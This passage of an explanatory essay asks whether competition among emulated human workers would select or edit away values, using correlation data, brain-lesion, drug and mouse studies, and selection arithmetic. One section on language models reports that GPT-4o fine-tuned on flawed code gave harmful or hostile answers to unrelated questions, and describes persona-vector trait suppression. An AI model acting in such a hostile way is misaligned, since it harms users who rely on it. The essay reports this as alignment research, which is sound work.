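Elinder and Erixson treated two people as twins if they had the same parents and were born in the same quarter of the same year. Their sample therefore mixes identical twins with fraternal ones, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. So some of the remaining link between ability and giving could come from genes that affect both.

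In 2024 Tobias Edwards and colleagues compared siblings using polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences associated with intelligence or years of schooling. Siblings with higher scores tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian than their brothers and sisters. Siblings inherit different versions of their parents' genes by chance, so the family's income or religion can't explain the difference. This looks like pleiotropy, in which the same genes affect several traits, but the effect on opinions may be indirect. The genes might keep someone in school longer, and school might change her politics.

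Other evidence suggests that schooling matters a good deal. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* followed 7,070 British people born in 1970 and found a strong association between intelligence at age 10 and liberal, antitraditional attitudes at 30. Educational qualifications explained part of this association, but occupational class explained none of it. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) describes a study of parents in which more years of schooling strengthened the link between intelligence and rejecting traditional norms. In Anglim and Marty's sample, values correlated more strongly with verbal ability, which depends heavily on learning, than with abstract reasoning.

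Childhood can affect both ability and values. *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, which used data on 24,140 people in the UK, found that those with disadvantaged childhoods had lower cognitive ability as adults and trusted other people less. A correlation between ability and trust would then partly reflect who had a hard childhood.

Researchers on a project at the Institute for Futures Studies propose a different explanation. If clever people follow moral arguments more easily, they will change their minds sooner when the better arguments favour a liberal view, and the rest of the population will catch up later. On this theory, the correlation is temporary, so scans made while opinion was changing would preserve it, but scans made fifty years later might not.

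These explanations matter less to an employer who scans adults than to one who wants to train or edit them. If the lawyer is generous only because of her parents, her copies will still be generous. The employer should therefore choose a template using the full correlation, 41 percent for giving, rather than the smaller figure for twins. The twin figure is closer to what he would need to predict how changing her intelligence would affect her generosity.

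### Choosing one person in a million

Suppose employers can scan any of 8 billion people and want only those whose drafting skill is one in a million. About 8,000 people qualify. If skill follows a bell curve, they average about 4.95 standard deviations above the mean. If a value also follows a bell curve, and its relation to skill is the same at every skill level, the group's average on that value is 4.95 times the correlation with skill, in standard deviations above the human mean. With a correlation of 0.1, that is about half a standard deviation.

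These drafters differ from one another on the value almost as much as people in general do, with a standard deviation 0.995 times as large. About 31 percent of them are below the human average on the value. People from the top tenth of humanity make up about 21 percent of the group, and people from the lowest tenth about 4 percent.

This partly supports the view that human values persist. If a thousand lineages from the group shared the work, they would have most of the variety in human values, with a moderate tilt towards values that correlate with skill. If a single lineage took over, a correlation of 0.1 would be little help in predicting its values.

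Employers who want to avoid a value that tends to rise with skill need skilled people who score low on it. The table gives the expected number of the 8,000 top drafters who are in the lowest tenth of humanity on such a value.

| Correlation of skill with the value | Average shift in the value, in standard deviations | Top drafters in the lowest tenth on the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | about 300 |
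| 0.2 | 1.0 | about 80 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | about 15 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | probably none |

The number of suitable candidates falls much faster than the average rises. A correlation of 0.3, which a psychologist might call moderate, explains only 9 percent of the variation in a value but removes 98 percent of the candidates. Even so, most rows of the table are consistent with the view that competition selects the values it favors, because an employer needs only one suitable person and 15 is more than enough.

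Each demand employers make shrinks the pool of candidates, so competition can fix a few values precisely or a larger number loosely. Caplan's humble workaholic with little personal life has to meet three demands. If each demand excludes nine people in ten, and the traits are unrelated to skill and to each other, eight of the 8,000 drafters meet all three, and a fourth demand would probably leave one or none. If employers asked only that people be on the preferred side of average for each trait, they could make about 13 demands before they were down to one candidate.

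A suitable replacement may also be a worse drafter. Suppose each standard deviation of skill raises output by 10 percent, and only one person in ten enjoys working on Saturdays. Among 8 billion people, the best drafter is typically about 6.3 standard deviations above average. If enjoying Saturday work is unrelated to skill, the best drafter among the 800 million who enjoy it is about 6.0 above average. Replacing the lawyer with that person lowers output by about 4 percent, but keeping her would lose 5 percent because she takes Saturdays off, so the employer replaces her.

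Suppose that skilled drafters tend to dislike Saturday work, with a correlation of −0.3 between skill and enjoying it. The best drafter who enjoys it then has a skill level of about 5.2. Replacing the lawyer would reduce output by about 11 percent, so the employer keeps her and she still has Saturdays off. A correlation can protect a value when the employer wants the very best worker, even if it leaves him plenty of highly skilled candidates who don't hold that value.

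The number of people available matters as much as the correlation. If only 1,000 people have agreed to be scanned, the best drafter is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, as in the earlier example, and the best of the hundred who enjoy Saturday work is about 2.5 above it. Replacing the lawyer with that person reduces output by about 7 percent, even though skill and enjoying Saturdays are unrelated. This loss is a reason to keep her despite her values, but it could disappear as more people agree to be scanned.

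### Beyond the range of the data

This arithmetic extends correlations from ordinary people to a group that almost no study has sampled. The Swedish voting figures show how badly this can fail. Overall turnout in the election was 45.5 percent, so a 30 percent increase is about 14 percentage points for each standard deviation of ability. At that rate, people 4.95 standard deviations above average would have a turnout of 113 percent. The effect must shrink at some level of ability, but the Swedish data can't show where, because the test put everyone with an IQ above 126, about one person in 25, in the same top category.

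The line seems to hold for moderately rare ability. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, a study of members of the high-IQ society Mensa, reports that earlier research found gifted people about 0.47 standard deviations above others in openness. If "gifted" means roughly the top 2 percent, their intelligence averages about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by Stanek and Ones' uncorrected correlation of 0.21 gives a predicted difference of 0.5, close to the reported 0.47. But the top 2 percent of humanity is 160 million people, 20,000 times as many as the drafters in the example.

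The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed exceptionally able children since the 1970s, offers some evidence that very able people still differ widely in values. In 1999 John Achter and colleagues reported that adding a values questionnaire taken at about 13 to test scores improved predictions of participants' degree subjects ten years later. The questionnaire couldn't have helped if the children had all valued the same things. Still, many of them were only in the top 1 percent of ability, and choosing physics over literature is very different from choosing whether to be copied for an hour and deleted.

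*The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* notes that many studies use non-random samples, and that statisticians can correct for a restricted range of talent. University students, for example, vary less in ability than the general population, which tends to make correlations look smaller. The correction assumes that the relation among students stays the same outside the range tested, so it can't show whether the relation changes among the most able people.

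Values and skill may be more closely linked at the very top. Most competent lawyers can draft well and still have friends, hobbies and free weekends, but the best drafter among 8 billion people may be someone who has thought about wording over dinner for thirty years. If so, devotion to the work might be almost uncorrelated with skill among ordinary lawyers yet nearly universal among the best. The best would then have the weak outside attachments that Caplan expects, even if nobody chose them for docility.

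The link could also be weaker among the most skilled people. Extreme skill may depend on a rare talent that has little to do with schooling. Intelligence goes with liberal attitudes partly through education, so if skill at this level does depend on such a talent, those attitudes might be less common among the best drafters than the usual correlation predicts. Nobody has tested enough people at this level to tell.

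Selection for output also differs from selection for test scores. Suppose output depends equally on talent and on willingness to work long hours, and the two are unrelated across people. Workers with one-in-a-million output would then be about 3.5 standard deviations above average in both. Copying these workers would spread workaholism through the economy, even though talented people were no more likely than others to be workaholics. Hanson's list is therefore better supported for traits that directly raise output, as diligence probably does, than for traits he includes because smart people tend to have them.

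A low correlation is only weak evidence that someone could edit the lawyer's values without harming her skill. Correlations measure how people differ, and some of what a mind needs hardly differs between people. The lawyer needs working memory both to follow a long clause and to keep in mind what she has promised her friends. If everyone had the same working memory, it would contribute nothing to the correlation between drafting skill and loyalty, but an edit that damaged it would harm both.

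## Whether a brain can be edited to change a value and spare a skill

Changes to the brains of injured patients, patients taking drugs that alter motivation, and laboratory animals are better evidence about edits than correlations across people are. These changes were all less precise than an edit to software could be, so their side effects may be worse than those an emulation would have.

### Three kinds of value

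A brain may store different kinds of value in different ways. An innate drive is a motive people don't have to learn, such as hunger or the wish for company. A learned preference is a like or dislike of something specific that comes from experience. Suppose the lawyer dislikes working on Saturdays because she spent years of Saturdays with her friends. A moral conviction is a belief about how people ought to act, together with some motive to act on it. For example, she thinks hiding a loophole in a contract is wrong.

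These values depend on each other. Her dislike of Saturday work may come partly from her drive for companionship, and her conviction about loopholes may come partly from sympathy for the people they hurt. An engineer who weakened her drive for companionship might make her more willing to work on Saturdays, but might also make her care less about her friends.

Drives and convictions also differ in how much an engineer would have to find. A drive may have a strength that can simply be turned up or down. A conviction about loopholes depends on concepts such as "contract" and "deceit", which the lawyer also uses whenever she drafts.

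### Moral judgement after brain damage

The best-known evidence that values can change while intelligence stays intact comes from damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central area at the front of the brain. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to this area on both sides. In some dilemmas, the only way to save several people was to harm one person directly, for instance by pushing him in front of a runaway trolley. The patients approved of this more often than other people did. Yet patients with this kind of damage generally keep their intelligence, can reason logically and can state the usual social rules.

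The evidence for this result comes from more than six people. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites three lesion studies that found it, and *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* notes the same shift in people with frontal head injuries and in people with a dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

The shift is also fairly narrow. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, these patients usually answer normally when a dilemma concerns something like cheating on taxes, but differ when they would have to cause serious bodily harm themselves. They also decide faster and show less of the slight sweating that accompanies emotion. In healthy people, more of this sweating goes with less willingness to endorse harm. The damage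 seems to weaken an emotional reaction while leaving knowledge of moral rules largely intact.

An employer would be unhappy with the result of such an edit, even though it seems to change a value and spare intelligence. The same review reports that the patients neglect intentions and judge actions mostly by their outcomes, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to do harm. A contract lawyer who could no longer tell an honest mistake from bad faith would be worse at her job, even if her IQ stayed the same.

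Patients with such damage can also manage their own lives very badly. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant in whom a tumour and the operation to remove it had damaged this part of the brain. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business venture that others had warned him about, and could take hours to choose a restaurant. A firm that tested an emulation of him only on intelligence would have thought the edit had no side effects.

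The damage doesn't produce consistent consequentialists either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A small share is better than nothing, but these patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple loss of emotion can't explain both results. It also notes that the dilemmas were imaginary, while the game was played for real money. An employer who wanted Shulman's consequentialist, willing to accept deletion for the greater good, might get someone who approves of pushing a stranger off a bridge but rejects a low wage out of anger.

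The age at which damage occurs also matters. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. A plausible explanation is that people need this area to learn moral rules, whereas adults have already learned them and keep much of that knowledge elsewhere. If so, an engineer who wanted to erase an adult lawyer's convictions, and not just weaken her feelings about them, would have to edit other areas as well.

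The hippocampus, which people need for forming new memories and imagining scenes, might be another of these places. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave similar dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. These patients approved of harming one person to save others less often than healthy people did, the opposite of the result in prefrontal patients. The hippocampal patients' skin responses also showed more arousal.

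This result suggests that values and skills may be hard to edit separately. The lawyer uses her hippocampus to remember what a client told her last week, which is part of her skill. If the same structure helps her imagine what it would be like to hurt someone, altering it could change both her memory and her morals, much as a mutation in a pleiotropic gene affects several traits.

Still, an injury destroys a whole patch of tissue, including cells unrelated to the trait under study, whereas an engineer working on an emulation could change only a few connections. The lesion studies are therefore good evidence that moral judgement can change without a fall in test scores, but much weaker evidence about how much damage a careful edit would do.

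### Drugs that strengthen a desire

People with Parkinson's disease lose brain cells that make dopamine, a signaling chemical that affects both movement and reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. About 17 percent of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with about 7 percent of the others. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found a much higher rate of about 45 percent, but it also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medicines. In that survey, 15.1 percent of patients shopped compulsively and 4.2 percent gambled pathologically.

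Every behaviour in the survey was more common among people taking an agonist than among people who had never taken one. Most were also more common among current users than among people who had stopped. This suggests that the desires fade when people stop taking the drug, but a survey at one point in time can't show it, because people who stop may differ from those who continue. The disease alone is unlikely to be the cause, because doctors also prescribe agonists for restless legs and some pituitary tumours, and Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021) include those uses in their review of the problem, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*.

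This is the closest thing in medicine to adjusting the strength of a drive. The drug changes how strongly the brain responds to reward, but it contains no information about casinos or shoe shops, so the patient's own experience presumably determines what he then wants. A patient who starts gambling doesn't forget how to keep accounts as a result.

But a doctor can't choose which desire the drug affects. One patient gambles, another binges on food, and many develop no compulsion. In *Parkinson's Disease*, a study of outpatients without dementia, Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018) concluded that impulsivity makes these disorders more severe but doesn't cause them. If that is right, the same edit could have a mild effect in one lineage and a ruinous one in another, so a firm would have to test it again on every template.

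A person can also keep a skill but become less productive. Gatto and Aldinio (2019), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease. A Brief and Comprehensive Review*, note that the compulsions can have devastating financial, legal and personal consequences. A lawyer might still draft perfectly but be a bad hire because she gambles with her clients' money.

Edits to an emulation might avoid these side effects. Martins and colleagues explain that the drugs cause them by acting on reward pathways as well as on a pathway that patients need for movement. An engineer could change how an emulation's cells respond to dopamine in one pathway and leave the other as it was, which no doctor can do for a patient. But the reward pathway also helps people learn which actions work, so turning it down to make free Saturdays less appealing might also reduce the lawyer's satisfaction when a difficult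 clause comes out right.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

If the brain's basic drives are separate from its general ability to learn, an engineer could adjust the drives without changing what an emulated lawyer knows. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, argues for this kind of division in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of a series of posts on brain-like AI.

He calls the larger part the learning subsystem. It takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his view, it becomes useful only by learning during a person's life. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is the steering subsystem. Genes largely fix what it does. It controls some reactions directly and sends the learning subsystem reward signals that determine which behaviour a person learns.

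On this account, innate drives are circuits in the steering subsystem, but an explicit goal such as getting out of debt needs concepts that only the learning subsystem has. Byrnes still thinks all motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. Smigrodzki had earlier made a similar distinction between tangled, inborn structures and a cortex that learns.

Byrnes argues that social instincts such as sympathy, guilt and loyalty are not essential to general intelligence. His main example is high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science, language and even ethics without being moved by the ethics. He also mentions people with autism, people with schizophrenia and SM, a woman who lacks an amygdala and has few negative social emotions. All of these people have general intelligence, but their social instincts differ greatly.

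These examples show that a mind can be intelligent without the usual social drives, but not that the lawyer would stay the same if somebody removed hers at forty. A sociopath has had a lifetime to learn other ways of predicting people. The lawyer may predict a client's reaction by noticing how she would feel in the client's place, and after the edit she would have to learn another method.

An edit can also be easier if it is made later in life. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AI would need an inborn curiosity drive early in its training but could probably manage without it later, because by then it would have learned that seeking information is useful. If the same is true of people, an engineer could weaken some drives in an adult emulation with little loss of skill, although a child without them would never have become a good lawyer. Weakening a drive also wouldn't immediately remove the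 habits learned from it.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of the theory, describes circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem from activity in the learning subsystem. If Saturdays with friends repeatedly satisfied the lawyer's drive for company, an assessor would learn to connect the thought of a free Saturday with that reward, and the thought of a Saturday at the office with its absence.

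An engineer could then make the change in several places. Weakening her drive for company would affect all her relationships, and altering her concept of Saturday might make her miss weekend deadlines. Weakening the link between the thought of Saturday work and the unpleasant feeling would disturb much less, if the engineer could find it. But with her drive for company intact, she might learn to dislike Saturday work again after a few lonely weekends. This would be a nuisance if the copy ran for twenty years, but wouldn't matter if it ran only for an afternoon.

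An experiment on mice suggests that the connection between a memory and an emotion can change while the memory stays. In 2014 Roger Redondo and colleagues labelled hippocampal cells that were active while male mice received shocks in a particular place. They later used light to reactivate those cells while the mice spent time with females. Before this, the mice avoided the part of a test area where the light activated the cells, but afterwards they tended to seek it out. Reactivating labelled cells in part of the amygdala did not reverse their reaction in this way. So even for one simple memory, the result depends on where an engineer intervenes, and the experiment did not test whether a complex skill would survive.

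An Asterisk article gives some evidence for the two-part division. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many specialised instincts there. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. But according to the article, the theory is "far from validated in its details".

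The steering subsystem isn't completely fixed, either. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes an animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and one in rats that raises the appetite for salt after repeated shortages. He thinks such circuits may have only a few adjustable quantities, perhaps just one. If human drives work the same way, resetting a drive would be far easier than finding which of the brain's billions of connections store a religion.

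One objection is that the cortex doesn't start from scratch. When researchers keep an animal's eyes shut from birth, its visual cortex still has cells that respond to edges at particular angles. A defender of Byrnes can reply that waves of activity in the retina train the cortex before the eyes open, and disrupting those waves disrupts the cortex. But if the cortex also has inborn structure, some drives may be partly built into the tissue that learns to draft contracts, and it would be harder to change a value without damaging the skill.

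The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a different objection in *The heritability of human values*, a criticism of shard theory, which draws heavily on Byrnes's picture to explain how rewards shape values. Miller pointed out that genes account for much of the variation in people's values, which he thought a theory based on learning couldn't easily explain. Byrnes replied that inborn rewards can change with age without any learning, as when sex drive rises at puberty. His reply seems right as far as it goes. Genes could make someone religious by setting the strength of a few drives, even if she learned the religion itself. An engineer can therefore learn very little from heritability about where to make the edit.

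### Signals spread across the brain

In many parts of the brain, individual neurons do more than one job, which would make editing harder. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. Many cells responded to combinations, such as a particular picture at a certain point in one version of the task. When the monkeys made mistakes, the cells' activity distinguished fewer combinations, which suggests that this mixing helps the animals perform the task.

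A cell that responds to several things doesn't make a clean edit impossible. Suppose two neurons both carry a signal a, which the lawyer needs for drafting, and a signal b, which makes her dislike Saturday work:

neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

Silencing either neuron damages both signals. But the average of the two neurons is exactly a, so an engineer who set both to that average would remove b completely and leave a untouched. The edit then targets a pattern across neurons rather than a single neuron.

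This works because the signals add up. If a neuron's response instead depends on a multiplied by b, removing b also removes whatever that neuron contributed to drafting. The monkeys' neurons often combined signals in this second way.

The most extensive recordings come from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that train mice on the same task with the same equipment. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The researchers inserted 699 probes across 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units, some of which combined signals from several neurons. Of these units, 75,708 passed strict quality checks as well-isolated neurons.

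In the task, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received a drop of water for a correct answer, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a mistake. The trained mice answered correctly about 81 percent of the time.

Signals about the mouse's coming choice appeared in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. In the tenth of a second before the wheel first moved, about 4 percent of neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was going to turn it, even after the researchers allowed for what was on the screen. About 0.5 percent fired differently depending on which side the pattern appeared on. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems handle the task.

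Signals after the outcome were even more widespread. The researchers could tell from activity in nearly every area whether a mouse had just received water or noise, and in many areas they could tell almost perfectly.

If the lawyer's brain is similar, no single region holds her choices, and an edit to what she finds rewarding could have effects almost everywhere. But the map is weaker evidence against clean edits than it seems, because mice lick when they get water, and much of the reward signal rose and fell in time with the licking, about ten times a second. The signal may therefore partly reflect movement. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, a July 2026 preprint by Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, strengthens that worry. It reports that the movements of mice trained to lick in sequences could be decoded from more than 20 brain regions. To separate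 reward from movement, Meshulam and colleagues suggest stimulating dopamine cells directly, so that an animal gets a reward without moving, or comparing the same licks when it is thirsty and when it has drunk its fill.

A widespread signal may still have a source small enough to edit, because a region can carry a signal without producing it. The outcome signals reached many areas at roughly the same time, which Meshulam and colleagues take to suggest a common broadcast. In earlier experiments, silencing regions with strong task signals had little effect on behaviour. But the outcome signals were recorded in mice turning a wheel for water, so they don't show how a brain holds moral convictions.

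### What edits do to language models

Language models are the only large networks that researchers routinely edit and then test for both abilities and something like values.

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained the model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. It then answered selected questions unrelated to code in harmful or hostile ways about 20 percent of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to try to avoid this, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The training shifted the model's internal activity in overlapping ways for the training prompts and for unrelated questions, as one would expect if its responses to both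 depend on something shared.

Other edits are more selective. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors" in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers average a model's internal activity when it displays a trait and when it doesn't, then subtract the second average from the first. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the model's activity suppresses the trait. This is the two-neuron calculation on a much larger scale. Chen and colleagues found that strongly suppressing a trait while a model was answering could lower its score on a broad test of knowledge. Applying the vector during training instead limited unwanted changes in character with little loss of ability.

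Large networks can therefore have both entangled and fairly separable traits, and the editing method affects which an engineer finds. Brains may be harder or easier to edit than language models. A language model has learned to imitate many writers, so an edit may only have to move it from one character towards another. The lawyer has been one person all her life, so her character may be harder to shift without damage. But if Byrnes is right, her brain has separate circuits for its basic drives, which a language model lacks. Researchers can also prompt a model to be kind or cruel thousands of times and compare the results, whereas they can't get the lawyer to be sincerely religious on one run and sincerely atheist on the next.

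### Which values look removable

The strength of an innate drive looks like the best candidate for an edit that leaves skills intact. Drugs already change drives in people who keep their knowledge, and some drives in animals depend on small circuits. The main danger, also seen with these drugs, is that a drive affects many activities at once. A firm could probably make the lawyer want less social contact, but it couldn't be confident that she would still work well with colleagues.

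It might also be possible to remove a learned preference, though this is less certain. The mouse experiment shows that an animal can react differently to the same memory, but the lawyer's dislike of Saturday work grew out of years of experience. That dislike should be easier to remove if she acquired it away from her work. Her love of exact wording is also partly a learned preference, but it may be harder to remove because she has relied on it in every contract she has drafted.

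Moral convictions look especially hard to edit. Brain damage can weaken the feelings behind them, but it also disturbs judgement and leaves much of the content in place. An engineer might make the lawyer feel less strongly about deceiving people. But removing only her objection to loopholes, while keeping her honest with her employer and alert to other people's loopholes, would take far more knowledge than anyone has. Her faith is probably even harder to edit, because it draws on many other parts of her mind.

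An employer can still profit from an imperfect edit, such as one that recovers the 5 percent of output lost to free Saturdays but makes the lawyer's drafting 2 percent worse. Edits could therefore become common well before they can change a value without harming a skill.

Researchers could test the role of shared learning in mice long before anyone emulates a person. They could train mice on the wheel task and separately teach them to dislike a particular chamber and like a particular smell. They would then reverse the dislike of the chamber by reactivating labelled cells, as Redondo's team did. A control group would get the same stimulation in randomly chosen cells. A clean edit would reverse the dislike without changing the liking for the smell or reducing accuracy on the wheel task. This should hold even for the faintest patterns, where a small loss of accuracy should be easiest to see.

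Another group of mice would learn the wheel task inside the disliked chamber, so the skill and the dislike would develop together. If the edit spared the skill in mice that had learned the two separately but harmed it in mice that had learned them together, how a value was acquired would matter more than what kind of value it was. The lawyer's faith might then be easier to remove than her love of exact wording, even though a religion seems much larger. If the edit spared the skill in both groups, whole-mind linkage would look considerably weaker.

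With emulations, a firm could run an edited lawyer beside an unedited copy. Suppose the quality of her contracts varies with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the firm wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need about 1,570 contracts from each version, which many copies working in parallel could draft in a day. But Eslinger and Damasio's accountant would probably have done well on a day's work. Damage like his would show up only in a much longer trial in which the lawyer managed money, dealt with colleagues and made decisions that nobody had set as a test.

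## How many rounds of selection a linked value could survive

Even after an edit passes every test, most of the workforce still has the lawyer's old value at first, because edited copies have to displace unedited ones. A linked value therefore survives until someone finds a usable edit and the edited copies spread.

### A model with invented inputs

Suppose one contract lawyer in 1,000 is an edited copy, and in each selection round edited copies earn 1 + s times as much as the others. Copying follows earnings, so the ratio of edited to unedited lawyers (the odds) also grows by a factor of 1 + s per round. The odds start at 1 to 999, and edited copies make up half the workforce when the odds reach 1 to 1. The number of rounds this takes is:

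rounds to reach half = ln(999) / ln(1 + s)

It takes about 349 rounds if the edit raises earnings by 2 percent, and about 72 if it raises them by 10 percent. The lawyer's lineage grew to half the workforce by the same arithmetic earlier, but here selection works against one of her values.

If somebody has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a usable edit in each round, the average wait is 1/0.005, or 200 rounds. Including that wait, the value lasts about 549 rounds if the edit raises earnings by 2 percent, and about 272 if it raises them by 10 percent. These inputs are illustrative, since there are no emulated lawyers to measure, so the model is only useful for seeing which inputs make a large difference.

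The number of rounds also varies widely around the average by chance. Somebody finds the edit within about 21 rounds in 10% of cases, while the search takes more than 459 rounds in another 10%.

The starting share matters much less. Starting from one edited copy in a million instead of one in 1,000 only doubles the number of rounds needed to reach half, because each round multiplies the odds by the same factor. Half the workforce still holds the old value at that point, and reducing the unedited copies to one in 1,000 takes as many rounds as it took the edited copies to grow from one in 1,000 to half.

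A firm can also spread an edit much faster than competition would. If it owns a million copies of the lawyer, it can edit the saved template, replace all the copies in the next round and sell the edit to other firms. Almost all of the time the value survived would then be time spent waiting for the edit. A careful firm might still go slowly, because the edit could cause damage like that in Eslinger and Damasio's accountant, which could take years to show.

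### The lawyer's three values

The lawyer's free Saturdays reduce her output by 5 percent, so a copy that doesn't mind weekend work earns 1/0.95, or about 1.053, times as much. Her faith has no effect on her output. Suppose that removing her love of exact wording would raise her output by 2 percent, because she would stop rereading clauses that are already sound, but would also lower her skill by 3 percent. The edited copy would then earn 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.989, times as much.

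| Value that the edit removes | Earnings of an edited copy, relative to an unedited one | Rounds to reach half | Average total with a 200-round wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of weekend work | 1.053 | 135 | 335 |
| Dislike of weekend work, if the edit makes drafting 2 percent worse | 1.032 | 222 | 422 |
| Faith | 1 | never | no limit |
| Love of exact wording | 0.989 | never | no limit |

Her dislike of weekend work disappears even if the edit does some damage, although the damage delays this by almost 90 rounds.

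Selection never removes her faith directly, because copies without it earn no more than copies with it. The model leaves out random drift and the possible decay of convictions that copies never act on, either of which might weaken her faith. Hitchhiking could also spread the loss of a value. If the edit that makes her willing to work on Saturdays also weakens her faith, the faith disappears in the same 335 rounds.

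Selection protects her love of exact wording. The ratio of copies without it to copies with it falls by about 1 percent each round and halves every 65 rounds. But this protection depends on how much skill copies lose when the value is edited out. If engineers reduced that loss from 3 percent to 1 percent, edited copies would earn about 1 percent more than the others and would make up half the workforce in about 708 rounds. The break-even loss is just under 2 percent. So a value that shares a cause with a skill may be safe for a long time, then start to disappear after a small improvement in editing technique.

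### Replacing the lawyer skips the wait

An employer who already has another template doesn't have to wait for an edit. If another drafter is as good as the lawyer and likes working on Saturdays, the new drafter's lineage needs only the 135 rounds to spread. The lawyer's faith disappears in those same rounds, as does her love of exact wording unless the new drafter shares it. Replacement can therefore eliminate a value that has no effect on output, even though editing would leave it in place.

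Replacing the lawyer can be slower than editing her if the replacement is a worse drafter. In an earlier example, the best person who enjoyed weekend work was a 4 percent worse drafter than the lawyer. Because the lawyer takes Saturdays off, the replacement still has an advantage, but it is only about 1 percent, and her lineage needs 660 rounds to reach half. An edited version of the lawyer would get there in 335 on average, including the wait for the edit. With these inputs, replacement is faster only if the newcomer is less than about 3 percent worse. In the example where skill and enjoying Saturdays had a correlation of −0.3, the replacement was 11 percent worse and could never have won by competition. The wait for an edit therefore matters most for values that go with rare ability, because employers can avoid other values by choosing someone else.

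Employers would probably keep finding better templates. *Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, predicts that the top few clans will slowly gain a larger share of jobs, partly because people keep learning which clans are best at which work. Templates may also go out of date. Hanson expects experience to make minds so inflexible that, within a few subjective centuries, an emulation can't compete with younger ones and has to retire. A firm could return to an early saved state of the lawyer, but it might prefer a new scan of a young person who learns faster. The lawyer's values would then disappear from contract law even though nobody had objected to them.

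### How quickly useful tweaks might arrive

Assuming a constant chance of finding an edit simplifies the arithmetic but is probably unrealistic. According to *Variations*, Hanson expects an early burst of exploration, after which the range of feasible tweaks to emulated minds grows slowly and "perhaps does not add much value".

Suppose the chance of finding a usable edit is 2 percent per round for the first 50 rounds and 0.1 percent per round after that. Somebody finds the edit in the first 50 rounds about 64 percent of the time. If nobody does, the average further wait is 1,000 rounds. The overall average wait is about 396 rounds, but half the time it is 35 rounds or less. On this forecast, a costly value is likely either to disappear early or to last a very long time. Innate drives would probably disappear first, since they look easier to adjust than moral convictions.

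Tweaks that raise earnings only slightly also spread slowly. A tweak that raised earnings by 0.5 percent would need about 1,385 rounds to reach half the workforce through competition alone.

Hanson's estimate of near-subsistence wages assumes that 1,000 useful tweaks are already available. It is unclear how many of these would affect values, since many might only make a worker more alert or quicker to recover from a setback. If each of the 1,000 had one chance in 500 of removing the lawyer's dislike of Saturday work without harming her drafting, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one did. If each had one chance in 10,000, that chance would be under 10 percent.

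Hanson's other estimates make a long wait harder to believe. He estimates that most emulations would run at about 1,000 times human speed, give or take a factor of four. If a selection round lasted a month, an emulated neuroscientist would experience about 83 years per round, and she could experiment on emulated brains that ran as fast as she did. If finding one edit that every employer wants took an average of 200 rounds, a whole profession of such neuroscientists would have to work continuously for nearly 17,000 years.

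The title of Hanson's blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish* suggests a possible answer. The post addresses a related objection, that ordinary AI would follow emulations within hours and make their era too short to matter. If each extra year of research yields less than the one before, 17,000 years may accomplish much less than one would expect. The point is reasonable for research in general, but if Smigrodzki was right that neuroscience is slow mainly because its experiments are slow, past experience may be a poor guide to how fast these researchers would progress.

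### What researchers can emulate now

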